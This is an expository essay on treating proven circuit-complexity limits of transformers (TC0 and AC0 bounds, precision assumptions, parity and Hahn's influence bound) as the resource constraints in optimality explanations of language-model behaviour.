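# Transformer Expressivity Limits as Resource Constraints in Optimality Explanations

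## Optimality explanations and the limits of a network

An optimality explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by showing that it is the best achievable given a stated objective, data and constraints. Ecologists explain animal foraging this way, and psychologists have explained forgetting and errors of judgement. This kind of explanation suits trained neural networks unusually well, because training adjusts a network's parameters (its weights) to lower an explicit numerical loss. Identifying the constraints is harder. Theorists have proved limits on what transformers, the family of networks behind today's large language models, can compute with a fixed number of layers, whatever their weights. Some of these limits hold unconditionally, and others depend on conjectures in complexity theory. If they can serve as the constraints in an optimality explanation, researchers could derive some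 of a language model's failures from its architecture before anyone observes them.

### From rational analysis to bounded programs

The psychologist John Anderson gave this style of explanation its modern form around 1990, under the name rational analysis. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, list its six steps: specify the goals of the cognitive system, model the environment it has adapted to, make minimal assumptions about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare it with the data, and iterate. The method relied mainly on the model of the environment. Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, wrote that the predictions come from the environment's statistical structure and "not the assumed structure of the mind".

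Anderson's account of memory, for example, treats forgetting as the result of a sensible search policy rather than a defect of storage. Each item in memory has some probability p of being useful now, retrieving a useful item brings a gain G, and examining any item has cost C. Search should therefore stop once pG < C. What an optimal memory loses then depends on how p falls with time, which researchers can measure in the environment. The chance that a New York Times headline mentions Saddam Hussein, for instance, falls as a power function of the number of days since the last mention. Human recall also seems to decline as a power function of time, though Chater and Oaksford report a dispute over whether averaging across people produces the curve.

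The only computational limit in this account is that search considers items one at a time, using a fixed amount of resources on each. This turned out to be insufficient. When the psychologist Lael Schooler tested how elapsed time and contextual cues combine, time mattered more than an optimal match with the environment would imply, and Schooler attributed the difference to the underlying processing mechanisms. The account therefore had to be revised in its third step, the assumptions about computational limits, which Anderson had wanted to keep minimal.

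Computer scientists had meanwhile reached the same step from another side. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), began from the classical definition of a perfectly rational agent, which maximises expected value V over all possible functions f from the agent's observations to its actions, given a set of environments E:

f_opt = argmax { V(f, E) : f is any function at all }

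No real machine implements this function in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will find the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximised only over Feasible(M), the set of functions that some program running on machine M implements with its outputs arriving on time. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, which need only a program that answers eventually. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best among those M can run, and such a program exists for every machine.

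They meant it as a goal for designers, but in *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) turned it into a way of explaining behaviour. The theorist specifies a bounded machine, an environment and a utility function, solves for the best program, and compares its behaviour with people's. This method doesn't imply that people carry out the optimisation themselves.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, built a general method for cognitive science on the same idea. They define the ideal mind as the best of the biologically feasible minds. For single decisions they use a second formula, in which the best heuristic maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses. The method has five steps, and the fifth allows the theorist to revise the assumed resources when the predictions are wrong.

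### The constrained optimum of a language model

A language model receives a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training penalises each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The average of this penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Writing x for the context, y for the next token and p for the true distribution of the text:

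L(f) = E[ −log f(y | x) ] = H(y | x) + E[ KL( p(· | x) ‖ f(· | x) ) ]

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor, and does not depend on f. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far f's probabilities lie from the true ones, and is zero only when they agree. Without constraints, the optimum is therefore p itself, the true conditional distribution of the next token. Matching p is demanding. If the training text contains long multiplications followed by their correct products, p puts all its probability on the right digits, so a predictor that matches p must get the arithmetic right.

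The bounded version replaces this ideal with the best function that the network could compute. Let F be the constraint set, the set of functions available to the system. The constrained optimum is

f* = argmin { L(f) : f ∈ F }

or, equivalently, the member of F with the smallest average divergence from p. Two toy cases show how much depends on F. If F contains only functions that ignore the context, f* gives each token its overall frequency in the text, so "the" gets the same probability after "of" as after another "the". If F contains the functions that read the last token and nothing else, f* gives the frequency of each token after that one. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, but the behaviour is quite different.

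Membership in F is a hard limit, since no advantage in loss will bring in a function from outside it. One can instead let every function compete and charge for complexity, minimising L(f) + λC(f), where C(f) is the cost of the function and λ sets the price. The two can pull apart, as a pair of theorems in Russell and Subramanian makes plain. Suppose a program can choose among three decision procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline, the best choice is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, so a deadline at six seconds selects the second. With a cost of 0.05 per second and no deadline, the best choice maximises quality minus cost, and the third wins with 0.35 against 0.25 and 0.10. Now raise the quality of the third procedure as far as you like. At any fixed price it eventually wins, but it still misses the deadline.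 (Formally the deadline sits in the utility function, but its effect is to strike slow procedures off the list.)

Much of the resource-rational literature works with costs. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe the approach as putting the cost of cognitive resources into the agent's utility function. The most direct application to transformers so far, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), does the same. The study trained small transformers on sequences of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and ran parallel experiments on linear regression and classification. A network can predict the next ball in two sensible ways. One is to memorise the D training urns and predict as if the current urn is one of them. The other is to predict as if the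 urn could have any mix, which generalises to new urns. Memorising nearly always gives the lower training loss, yet at intermediate values of D the networks first behaved like the generalising predictor and only later shifted to the memorising one.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor is more complex, and its advantage in loss outweighs that only after enough training. They fitted their model's three free parameters to the networks' behaviour, and the model then predicted the networks' outputs under conditions not used in the fitting. This is good evidence for an optimality explanation of a trained transformer, but it isn't evidence about hard limits, because both predictors were available to the network throughout and the penalty for complexity was estimated by fitting.

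### Limited resources without a constraint set

The claim that a system does the best it can with limited resources has no content until we specify F, the set of functions those resources allow. For any network, we can let g be the function it computes and set F = {g}, which makes g the constrained optimum and the network optimal. This works for good and bad networks alike, so it doesn't explain the behaviour of either. In practice, the circularity is harder to see. For example, someone might notice that a network's predictions track the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, conclude that its resources must let it read only the last token, and then derive the same behaviour from that constraint.

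Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that the approach requires theorists to state the resources explicitly. Lieder and Griffiths, who helped develop the method, call revising constraints in light of data "a double-edged sword", since careless revision can rationalise behaviour that is simply irrational. They want constraints to come from independent measurements, such as psychometric tests of memory or the maximum firing rate of a neuron. Where no measurement exists, they would judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not built to fit, which is roughly the test that the urn model passed. The choice of constraint matters a good deal in practice because, in their example, a memory strategy that is optimal for someone who can hold seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

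Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made the objection more strongly in a commentary published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's article. They wrote that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Models of decision-making limit time, those of memory limit storage, and those of language limit the effort of communicating, so the result may be a collection of "just-so" stories. They propose using one constraint everywhere, a cap on information capacity.

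For a transformer, unlike a brain, we can define F without observing behavior, because the builders know the number of layers, the size of each and the precision of the arithmetic. F can be the set of functions that this architecture computes under some setting of its weights. This definition does not list the functions in F, though. To show that a function lies outside F, one has to rule out every possible setting of billions of weights. That requires a theorem, because testing networks one by one can never cover all the settings.

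Training may also fail to find f*. Chater and Oaksford point out that in the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, many routes are almost as short as the best one but follow quite different roads. Similarly, a network could come very close to the lowest achievable loss and still behave differently from f* on many inputs. The hard limit on loss holds however well a network is trained, because every network with that architecture computes a function in F and so cannot have a lower loss than f*. But predicting that a network will resemble f* requires evidence about training as well.

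### What happens in one forward pass

A transformer first converts each token of the context into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the visible positions (in a language model, that position and the earlier ones) and uses them to average vectors computed at those positions. The weights sum to one and can concentrate on a single token or spread over thousands. The second part, a small feedforward network or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability distribution over the next token. A forward pass is one run of this process,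 from the input tokens to that distribution.

Within a layer, the computer can process all positions at once, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the number of layers, not with the length of the text. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, contrast this with recurrent networks, an older design that updates an internal state token by token and so takes a thousand sequential steps to read a thousand tokens. A transformer may read the same text with as few as six layers. Having so few sequential steps makes training fast on parallel hardware, but it also limits what a transformer can compute.

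To generate text, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs another forward pass on the longer sequence. A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought) therefore runs many forward passes in sequence, each with the same fixed depth.

### Circuits and their classes

Complexity theorists used Boolean circuits to study shallow parallel computation long before transformers existed. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes bits as input and outputs bits. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on the way from input to output. To check whether eight bits are all 1, a circuit of two-input AND gates needs seven gates and a depth of three. If an AND gate can take any number of inputs, one gate is enough, and the depth is one. Depth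 corresponds to the time a parallel computation takes, and size to the amount of hardware.

Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The classes below group problems by how fast depth and size have to grow with n. All three require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates is bounded by some fixed power of n. When gates may take any number of inputs, a limit on depth alone would exclude nothing, because a constant-depth circuit can hold a lookup table of every possible input. For strings of 100 bits, the table has about 10^30 entries. With two-input gates, logarithmic depth by itself keeps the number of gates behind each output bit polynomial. Liu and colleagues note that constant-depth networks can likewise memorise any finite task if they are wide enough.

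- AC0 contains the problems solved by polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, built from AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs per gate. Adding two binary numbers is an example. A carry arrives at a given column exactly when some lower column produces one and every column in between passes it along, and a few levels of wide gates can check this for all columns at once.
- TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows the circuit to count. The obvious example is deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a problem that provably lies outside AC0.
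- NC1 contains the problems solved by polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates take two inputs. An example is the word problem of the group of permutations of five objects: given a long list of shuffles of five cards, find the order in which the cards end up. A circuit can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which brings 1,024 shuffles down to one in ten rounds.

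AC0 lies strictly inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. Liu and colleagues say that whether TC0 equals NC1 is a major open problem, and that the two are conjectured to differ. If they do, no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit with majority gates solves the card problem at every length. Several limits on transformers depend on that conjecture.

Under an assumption about numerical precision, everything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0. TC0 then contains F, though it may be much larger, so the best predictor in TC0 does at least as well as the best predictor the network could compute. However, complexity classes describe how resources grow as inputs get longer, whereas an actual network has a fixed size and a maximum context length. At any single length, a large enough lookup table can compute any function, so membership in TC0 doesn't rule out any function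 at that length.

Russell and Subramanian faced a version of this problem. They judged strict bounded optimality, which depends on every detail of one machine, too strong to allow many general results, so they proposed an asymptotic version. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case performance in sufficiently complex environments is at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine. They defended allowing the constant factor by analogy with sorting, where going from n² steps to n log n is a real advance but a constant-factor speedup is not. A circuit bound on transformers is also general because it is asymptotic, so someone still has to connect it to the input lengths at which people test real models.

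A second difficulty is that theorems about F may not yield predictions that a trained network could contradict. If a network did something that a correct theorem about F rules out, this would only show that the network did not satisfy one of the theorem's assumptions. The part of an optimality explanation that a network could refute is the claim that training brings it close to the best function in F, with the errors that this function would make.

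## Why one forward pass is a constant-depth circuit

Theorists show that a transformer's forward pass is in TC0 by translating the network into a circuit piece by piece and checking that the circuit's depth does not grow with the input length n. The translation works for every setting of the weights, which is necessary for any statement about the constraint set F. It requires a limit on how many bits each number in the network can hold, because without one even a single layer can compute anything.

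*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) describes a one-layer network that can recognise any set of bit strings. The network represents a 1 at position i as 1/p, where p is the i-th prime, and a 0 as zero. Attention adds these values, so the string 101 gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. Since 2 and 5 divide the denominator and 3 does not, the 1s must be at positions 1 and 3. This single number encodes the entire input, and the feedforward part can turn it into the right answer because the proof lets that part compute any function.

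No real network works this way. For a long string of 1s, the denominator alone takes more than n bits to write down. Merrill and colleagues therefore switched from arbitrary fractions to floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two. The sum of n such numbers takes only slightly more bits than the numbers themselves, and Merrill and colleagues proved that every value in the network then fits into O(log n) bits, or at most a constant times log n. That is enough to identify a position (17 bits for 100,000 tokens) but not enough to store the text, so no single vector can hold a long input.

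### From layers to gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the more general proof. It assumes log precision from the start, meaning that the vector at each position and every intermediate result have at most c log n bits for some constant c. Two kinds of circuit are then enough to build the whole network.

A constant-depth circuit can compute any function of c log n bits with a lookup table. The function has only n^c possible inputs, so the circuit can give each of them its own AND gate. For each output bit, an OR gate then combines the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the depth is three. At n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function reads 20 bits and the table has about a million rows, which is large but polynomial in n. The same construction covers exponentials, division of short numbers and a feedforward network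 with any weights.

A lookup table can't add n numbers, because together they have far too many bits, so the circuit needs to count. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, and it can be built by adding constant inputs to a majority gate. To count the 1s among n bits, a circuit applies the thresholds from 1 to n in parallel and takes the largest one that is met. To add n 16-bit numbers, it first counts the 1s in each of the 16 binary columns, then shifts the 16 counts to match their columns and adds them, which again takes constant depth. We call the depth of the complete addition circuit δ.

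Attention computes, for each position i,

Σ_j [ s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i ] · h_j, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j)

Here h_j is the vector at position j, and s is the function that scores how much position i should attend to position j. The circuit for one layer has five stages:

1. Lookup tables compute the score s(h_i, h_j) for all pairs of positions in parallel (depth 3).
2. Addition circuits sum the scores for each position to get Z_i (depth δ).
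3. Lookup tables divide each score by Z_i and multiply the result by h_j (depth 3).
4. Addition circuits sum these weighted vectors (depth δ).
5. Lookup tables apply the rest of the layer, including the feedforward network (depth 3).

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2δ. Converting the tokens into vectors at the start takes one more lookup, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2δ)d. If δ were 5, a 100-layer transformer would have depth 1,903, whether the input had ten tokens or ten million. Only the number of gates grows with the input's length, and it grows polynomially.

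The proof doesn't depend on the particular form of s or the feedforward network, so it covers softmax attention, which practical models use, as well as many functions that no transformer computes. The result applies only to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output.

### One network for all lengths

A circuit family may use unrelated circuits for different input lengths, so it can solve some problems that no algorithm can. One example is deciding, from a string of n 1s, whether the n-th program in some fixed list ever halts. A circuit family can solve this because there is only one such string of each length, and the circuit for that length can have the right answer built in.

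A transformer uses one set of weights for all input lengths, so a bound that allows separate hard-coded answers for each length is looser than necessary. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem excludes such answers by placing log-precision transformers in logspace-uniform TC0, where a single program using only O(log n) memory must be able to print the circuit for any input length n.

Uniform classes are also easier to compare with ordinary algorithms. Any problem in logspace-uniform TC0 can be solved with logarithmic memory, so it is no harder than deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph. If this class differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no log-precision transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

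### Where the attention goes

The first circuit bounds for transformers assumed hard attention, in which each position puts all its weight on one other position. The circuit therefore doesn't have to sum over n positions, so it needs no threshold gates. As Merrill and colleagues recount, earlier work by Michael Hahn and by Yiding Hao and colleagues put these transformers in AC0, with no restriction on the feedforward part. This means a hard-attention transformer cannot decide whether a long string has more 1s than 0s.

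Trained transformers can decide whether a binary string contains more 1s than 0s, which hard-attention transformers cannot do for strings of arbitrary length. Merrill and colleagues studied saturated attention, which divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. If every position gets the same score, the average is the fraction of 1s in the string, so one layer is enough to decide the majority. They also trained one-layer transformers on this task, using strings of about 50 symbols on average, and tested them on strings up to five times as long. The network without positional information generalised best. Hard attention is therefore too weak a model to define the constraint set of a real transformer.

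The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) says that only softmax attention is widely used in practice. Softmax gives every visible position some weight, in proportion to the exponential of its score. The 2021 proof did not extend to softmax because exponentials can make numbers much longer. The 2022 proof avoids this problem by assuming that the network rounds all results to O(log n) bits, so the details of rounding matter.

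### Rounding after every addition

In the proof above, the circuit computes the whole sum and rounds it at the end. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. One common 16-bit format has 11 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but not 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050. A circuit that adds column by column may therefore get a different answer from the machine it is meant to simulate.

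*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for transformers that add terms one at a time and round at each step. Its first result assumes constant precision, meaning that the number of bits doesn't grow with the input length. The running total can then take only finitely many values. Rounded addition also preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same term is added to both. Repeatedly adding the same block of terms therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. Because the total can't cycle, it can't record whether the number of terms so far is odd or even. Classical theorems about automata show that AC0 circuits can compute such sums, so the whole forward pass is in AC0.

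Li and colleagues' second result is that the TC0 bound holds for log-precision fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point, even with rounding at every step. They left the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers, which also have an exponent and are closer to what hardware uses. The best-known statement, that log-precision transformers lie in TC0, therefore depends on assumptions about both how transformers add numbers and how many bits they keep.

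### When the bound is exact

All these results show that a transformer can do no more than a certain class of circuits, but it may well do less. In each layer, attention compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or even n^10 gates. Li and colleagues proved that log-precision fixed-point transformers compute exactly the problems in non-uniform TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n, but strictly fewer if the vectors may grow only logarithmically.

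Padding is another way to get the missing space. A padded transformer receives the input followed by a number of blank symbols polynomial in n, each with its own position in every layer. In 2025 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that padded transformers with saturated attention, log precision and one set of weights for all lengths compute exactly first-order-uniform TC0. First-order uniformity requires a fixed logical formula to describe the circuits, which is stricter than logspace uniformity.

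In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked which architectural choices affect this result. They allowed a different transformer for each input length, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can construct it. Constant precision then gives exactly logspace-uniform AC0, and precision that grows at least logarithmically gives exactly logspace-uniform TC0. Softmax and saturated attention give the same classes, as do narrow and wide vectors if each position has enough bits in total to distinguish n positions.

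With padding, a network that stores log n bits at each position reaches TC0 if it stores them as one long number, but stays in AC0 if it stores them as many short ones. Running the same block of layers about (log n)^k times raises the class to TC^k or AC^k, whose circuits have depth of that order.

The equivalence has one gap for softmax. Svete and colleagues make the softmax sharper as inputs get longer so that it imitates saturated attention exactly. They say it is unclear whether a softmax transformer with a single set of weights can do the same at every length.

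| Attention | Numbers | What one forward pass computes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | floating-point or arbitrary fractions | at most AC0 | reported by Merrill and colleagues |
| Saturated | arbitrary fractions | anything | Merrill and colleagues |
| Saturated | floating-point | at most non-uniform TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Any | log precision, sums rounded at the end | at most logspace-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
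| Softmax | constant precision, rounded at each step | at most non-uniform AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | log precision, fixed-point, rounded at each step | at most non-uniform TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax or saturated, padded | constant precision | exactly logspace-uniform AC0 | Svete and colleagues |
| Softmax or saturated, padded | log precision or more | exactly logspace-uniform TC0 | Svete and colleagues |

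An ordinary model receives no such padding, so the last two rows give only upper bounds on what it can compute. But they show that attention and feedforward layers can solve any problem in logspace-uniform TC0 if they have enough blank positions.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

The containments in the table are theorems. To use one to prove that a transformer can't solve some problem, we also need to know that the problem lies outside the class. AC0 and TC0 differ greatly in this respect.

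Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved unconditionally in the early 1980s that AC0 does not contain parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A constant-precision transformer that rounds at each step therefore cannot compute parity at every length, whatever its weights. TC0 does contain parity, because a TC0 circuit can count the 1s and output the last bit of the count.

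The usual candidate for a problem outside TC0 is the five-card shuffling problem, which is among the hardest in NC1. It lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 differs from NC1, which is still a conjecture. *Topology inside NC¹* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little is known even about smaller classes. Suppose we add to AC0 a gate that tests whether the number of 1s among its inputs is a multiple of six. Nobody has ruled out that polynomial-size circuits of this kind can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Such circuits lie within TC0, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would rule this out.

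The known lower bounds on threshold circuit size are correspondingly weak. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) reports that the strongest ones stop at the boundary between depth two and depth three. At depth two, a particular function needs roughly n^1.5 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. For larger fixed depths, the known bounds are only slightly above linear. A proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would have to show that, at every constant depth, the problem needs more gates than any fixed power of n.

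A result by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich also suggests that separating TC0 from NC1 will be hard. Many proofs of circuit lower bounds rely on an easily tested property that most functions have but no function computed by small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich showed that a proof of this kind against TC0 would break any pseudorandom function that TC0 circuits can compute, because the property could be used to tell the function's outputs apart from random ones. Cryptographers have a candidate for such a function that they believe is secure. If they are right, separating TC0 from NC1 requires a different kind of proof.

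Computing the permanent of a square matrix is provably outside a uniform version of TC0, without assuming any conjecture. The permanent is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 theorem by Eric Allender that the permanent is not in log-time-uniform TC0. Since log-time uniformity is the same as first-order uniformity for TC0, this theorem and the 2025 result on padding together imply that a log-precision transformer with saturated attention and one set of weights for all input lengths cannot compute the permanent. However, the permanent is far harder than most tasks used to test language models, so this result is of limited use for explaining their mistakes.

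### The results of autumn 2026

No proof that TC0 and NC1 are equal, or that they differ, had appeared by early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several other old questions in complexity theory that autumn. The *Theoretical Computer Science* part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers results up to 7 October, has 40 groups of papers, and none of the headings concerns the two classes.

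In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which means the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits built from additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. The new lower bound for matrix multiplication also holds only for arithmetic circuits, and Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no corresponding proof for Boolean circuits.

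Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the paper on matrix multiplication also contains a Boolean result, the first lower bound above linear for deciding whether all items in a list are different. The bound is n times a power of log n. TC0 circuits may have any polynomial number of gates, so a bound of this size cannot show that a problem is outside TC0.

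The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October bears more directly on attention, though it concerns running time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables, for some constant c above zero. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible time approaches 2^n as the number of variables per condition increases. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than either version allows, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

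None of the circuit bounds on transformers used these hypotheses, so the constraint set is unaffected. But some results about how fast a computer can evaluate attention did use them. The direct method takes about n² steps. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) showed that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can approximate attention in substantially fewer steps once the numbers in its input matrices are large enough. Because SETH has failed, this argument no longer establishes the lower bound. The bound may still be true, but anyone who wants to rely on it needs a new argument.

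### Choosing the precision

Whether parity belongs to the constraint set depends on an assumption about arithmetic precision. Constant precision is the realistic choice in the limit of very long inputs, which is all that a circuit class describes, because a machine's number format doesn't grow with the length of the text.

For a real model, it is more useful to ask whether the precision runs out at the lengths that matter. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens as an example of a real context window. Suppose a machine counts the tokens in such a context by adding 1 for each. With 11 significant bits, the total stops increasing at 2,048, less than one per cent of the way through. Averaging instead of counting doesn't help, because scaling all the terms down leaves the relative rounding error unchanged. With the 24 significant bits of the standard 32-bit format, the total stops increasing only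 at 16,777,216, about 64 times the length of the context. A machine that keeps its running sums in this format can therefore count every token exactly, and log precision describes it better over this range.

The order of addition matters too. If the 11-bit machine adds numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, it counts 4,096 tokens without error. Li and colleagues' AC0 proof covers only addition one term at a time, and they leave pairwise addition to future work. To determine which class applies, we therefore need to know the number format of the weights, the format in which the machine accumulates sums, and the order in which it adds.

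These are facts about hardware and software that a theorist can look up before testing the network. Choosing the circuit class after the test risks circularity, because the theorist could easily pick AC0 for a network that fails at parity and TC0 for one that succeeds.

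## Parity and the gap between expressible and learnable

Parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) is the simplest example of how what a circuit class can compute can differ from what trained transformers compute. A machine that reads one bit at a time needs only a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. A parallel machine has to combine all the bits in a fixed number of steps, and it can't ignore any of them because flipping any one bit flips the answer. Parity also arises in more ordinary tasks, such as evaluating a statement under a long chain of negations, which requires knowing whether the number of negations is odd or even.

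A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. A small transformer can express parity, but training finds a setting that computes it only for short strings.

### Hahn's influence bound

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first proofs of what attention cannot do. A hard-attention head attends only to the position with the highest score, so fixing a few bits to high-scoring values can keep the first-layer heads from attending to most of the others. Repeating this layer by layer, we can fix as little as 1 per cent of a sufficiently long string and leave an output that depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length. Flipping an unfixed bit that no longer affects the output still changes the parity, so the network gets one of the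 two strings wrong. The argument fails for a task such as checking that a string contains only 1s, because a single 0 determines the answer and a head can attend to a 0 wherever it appears.

Softmax attention fails differently, because with bounded weights it can't concentrate on one position in a long string. Suppose every attention score lies between −A and A. The share of attention that one position receives is then at most

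e^A / (n · e^(−A)) = e^(2A) / n

With A = 2 and a string of 10,000 bits, this is about 0.5%. Changing one bit therefore changes what the other positions receive from it by an amount of order 1/n. If the feedforward parts are smooth, a fixed number of layers can multiply that change by at most a constant, so the influence of one bit on the final output shrinks as 1/n.

Hahn then showed how this affects the loss, using a process that emits 0s and 1s at random and may stop only when the number of 1s so far is even. An ideal predictor gives stopping a positive probability after an even number of 1s and zero probability after an odd number. But changing one bit switches between the two cases, so a network with bounded weights must make nearly the same prediction in both. As strings get longer, the network's cross-entropy approaches that of a predictor that ignores the context.

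This limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy, because the network could still give every odd string a probability slightly above one half and every even string one slightly below it. Hahn explained that comparable limits on accuracy were out of reach because a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate a uniform version of TC0 from NC1.

### A two-layer network that computes parity

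Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a network of exactly this kind, with two layers and vectors of nine numbers. Its input begins with a marker at position 0, where the network delivers its answer. Let n be the length including the marker. Each position i also receives the fraction i/n and a sign, which is positive at even positions and negative at odd ones. (The fraction is not a standard position code, but it is easy to compute.) The string 101 has n = 4 and k = 2 ones, and the network handles it in four steps:

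1. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all four positions. Averaging gives every position the share of 1s, k/n = 2/4, and the share of markers, 1/n = 1/4.
2. The feedforward part computes [max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1)] / n at each position. This equals 1/n when i = k and zero everywhere else, so position 2 gets a flag of 1/4.
3. In the second layer, the marker collects the flag through two heads. One prefers odd positions and adds what it finds, while the other prefers even positions and subtracts it. With a moderate preference, each head gives its preferred positions a weight of 0.44 and the others 0.06.
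4. The flag is at an even position, so the result is 0.06 × 1/4 − 0.44 × 1/4, or about −0.095. A negative result means "even". The network's probability for "odd" is 0.476.

If the last bit changes to 0, then k falls to 1, the flag moves to position 1, and the result becomes +0.095. In effect, the network uses the count to select a position and then reads that position's sign.

For even n, the result is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets the strength of the heads' preference (c = 1 in the example). Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors. But at n = 1,000, the result is only about ±0.0000015, so the probability differs from one half only in the seventh decimal place, and the loss is almost the same as if the network always predicted one half.

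Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can restore this margin. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak added a layer that removes everything except the result s and its negative, leaving the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). With ε = 0, normalisation gives this vector the same magnitude however small s is, so only the sign of s affects the result. The output layer can then scale the normalised vector up to make the loss arbitrarily low at every input length.

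Layer normalisation with ε = 0 escapes Hahn's bound because dividing by an arbitrarily small spread can amplify a small change without limit. If ε is positive, each normalisation can amplify a change by at most 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, and for long strings the loss again approaches that of random guessing. Every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of used a positive ε.

They also tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes. None learned parity, in this setting or in many others. This may be because the hand-built network's answer is very sensitive to one weight, which the first head uses to compute k/n and which should equal 1. If the weight is too large by 0.2 per cent, the network counts 501 ones in a string that has 500, the flag moves by one position, and the answer reverses. The loss therefore oscillates rapidly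 as the weight varies, which makes the right value hard to find by gradient descent.

Chiang and Cholak concluded that recognising a language, reaching a low cross-entropy on it and learning it are three separate questions. Their network recognises parity without layer normalisation, but its cross-entropy is poor. Adding layer normalisation with ε = 0 gives it a low cross-entropy, but training still doesn't find those weights.

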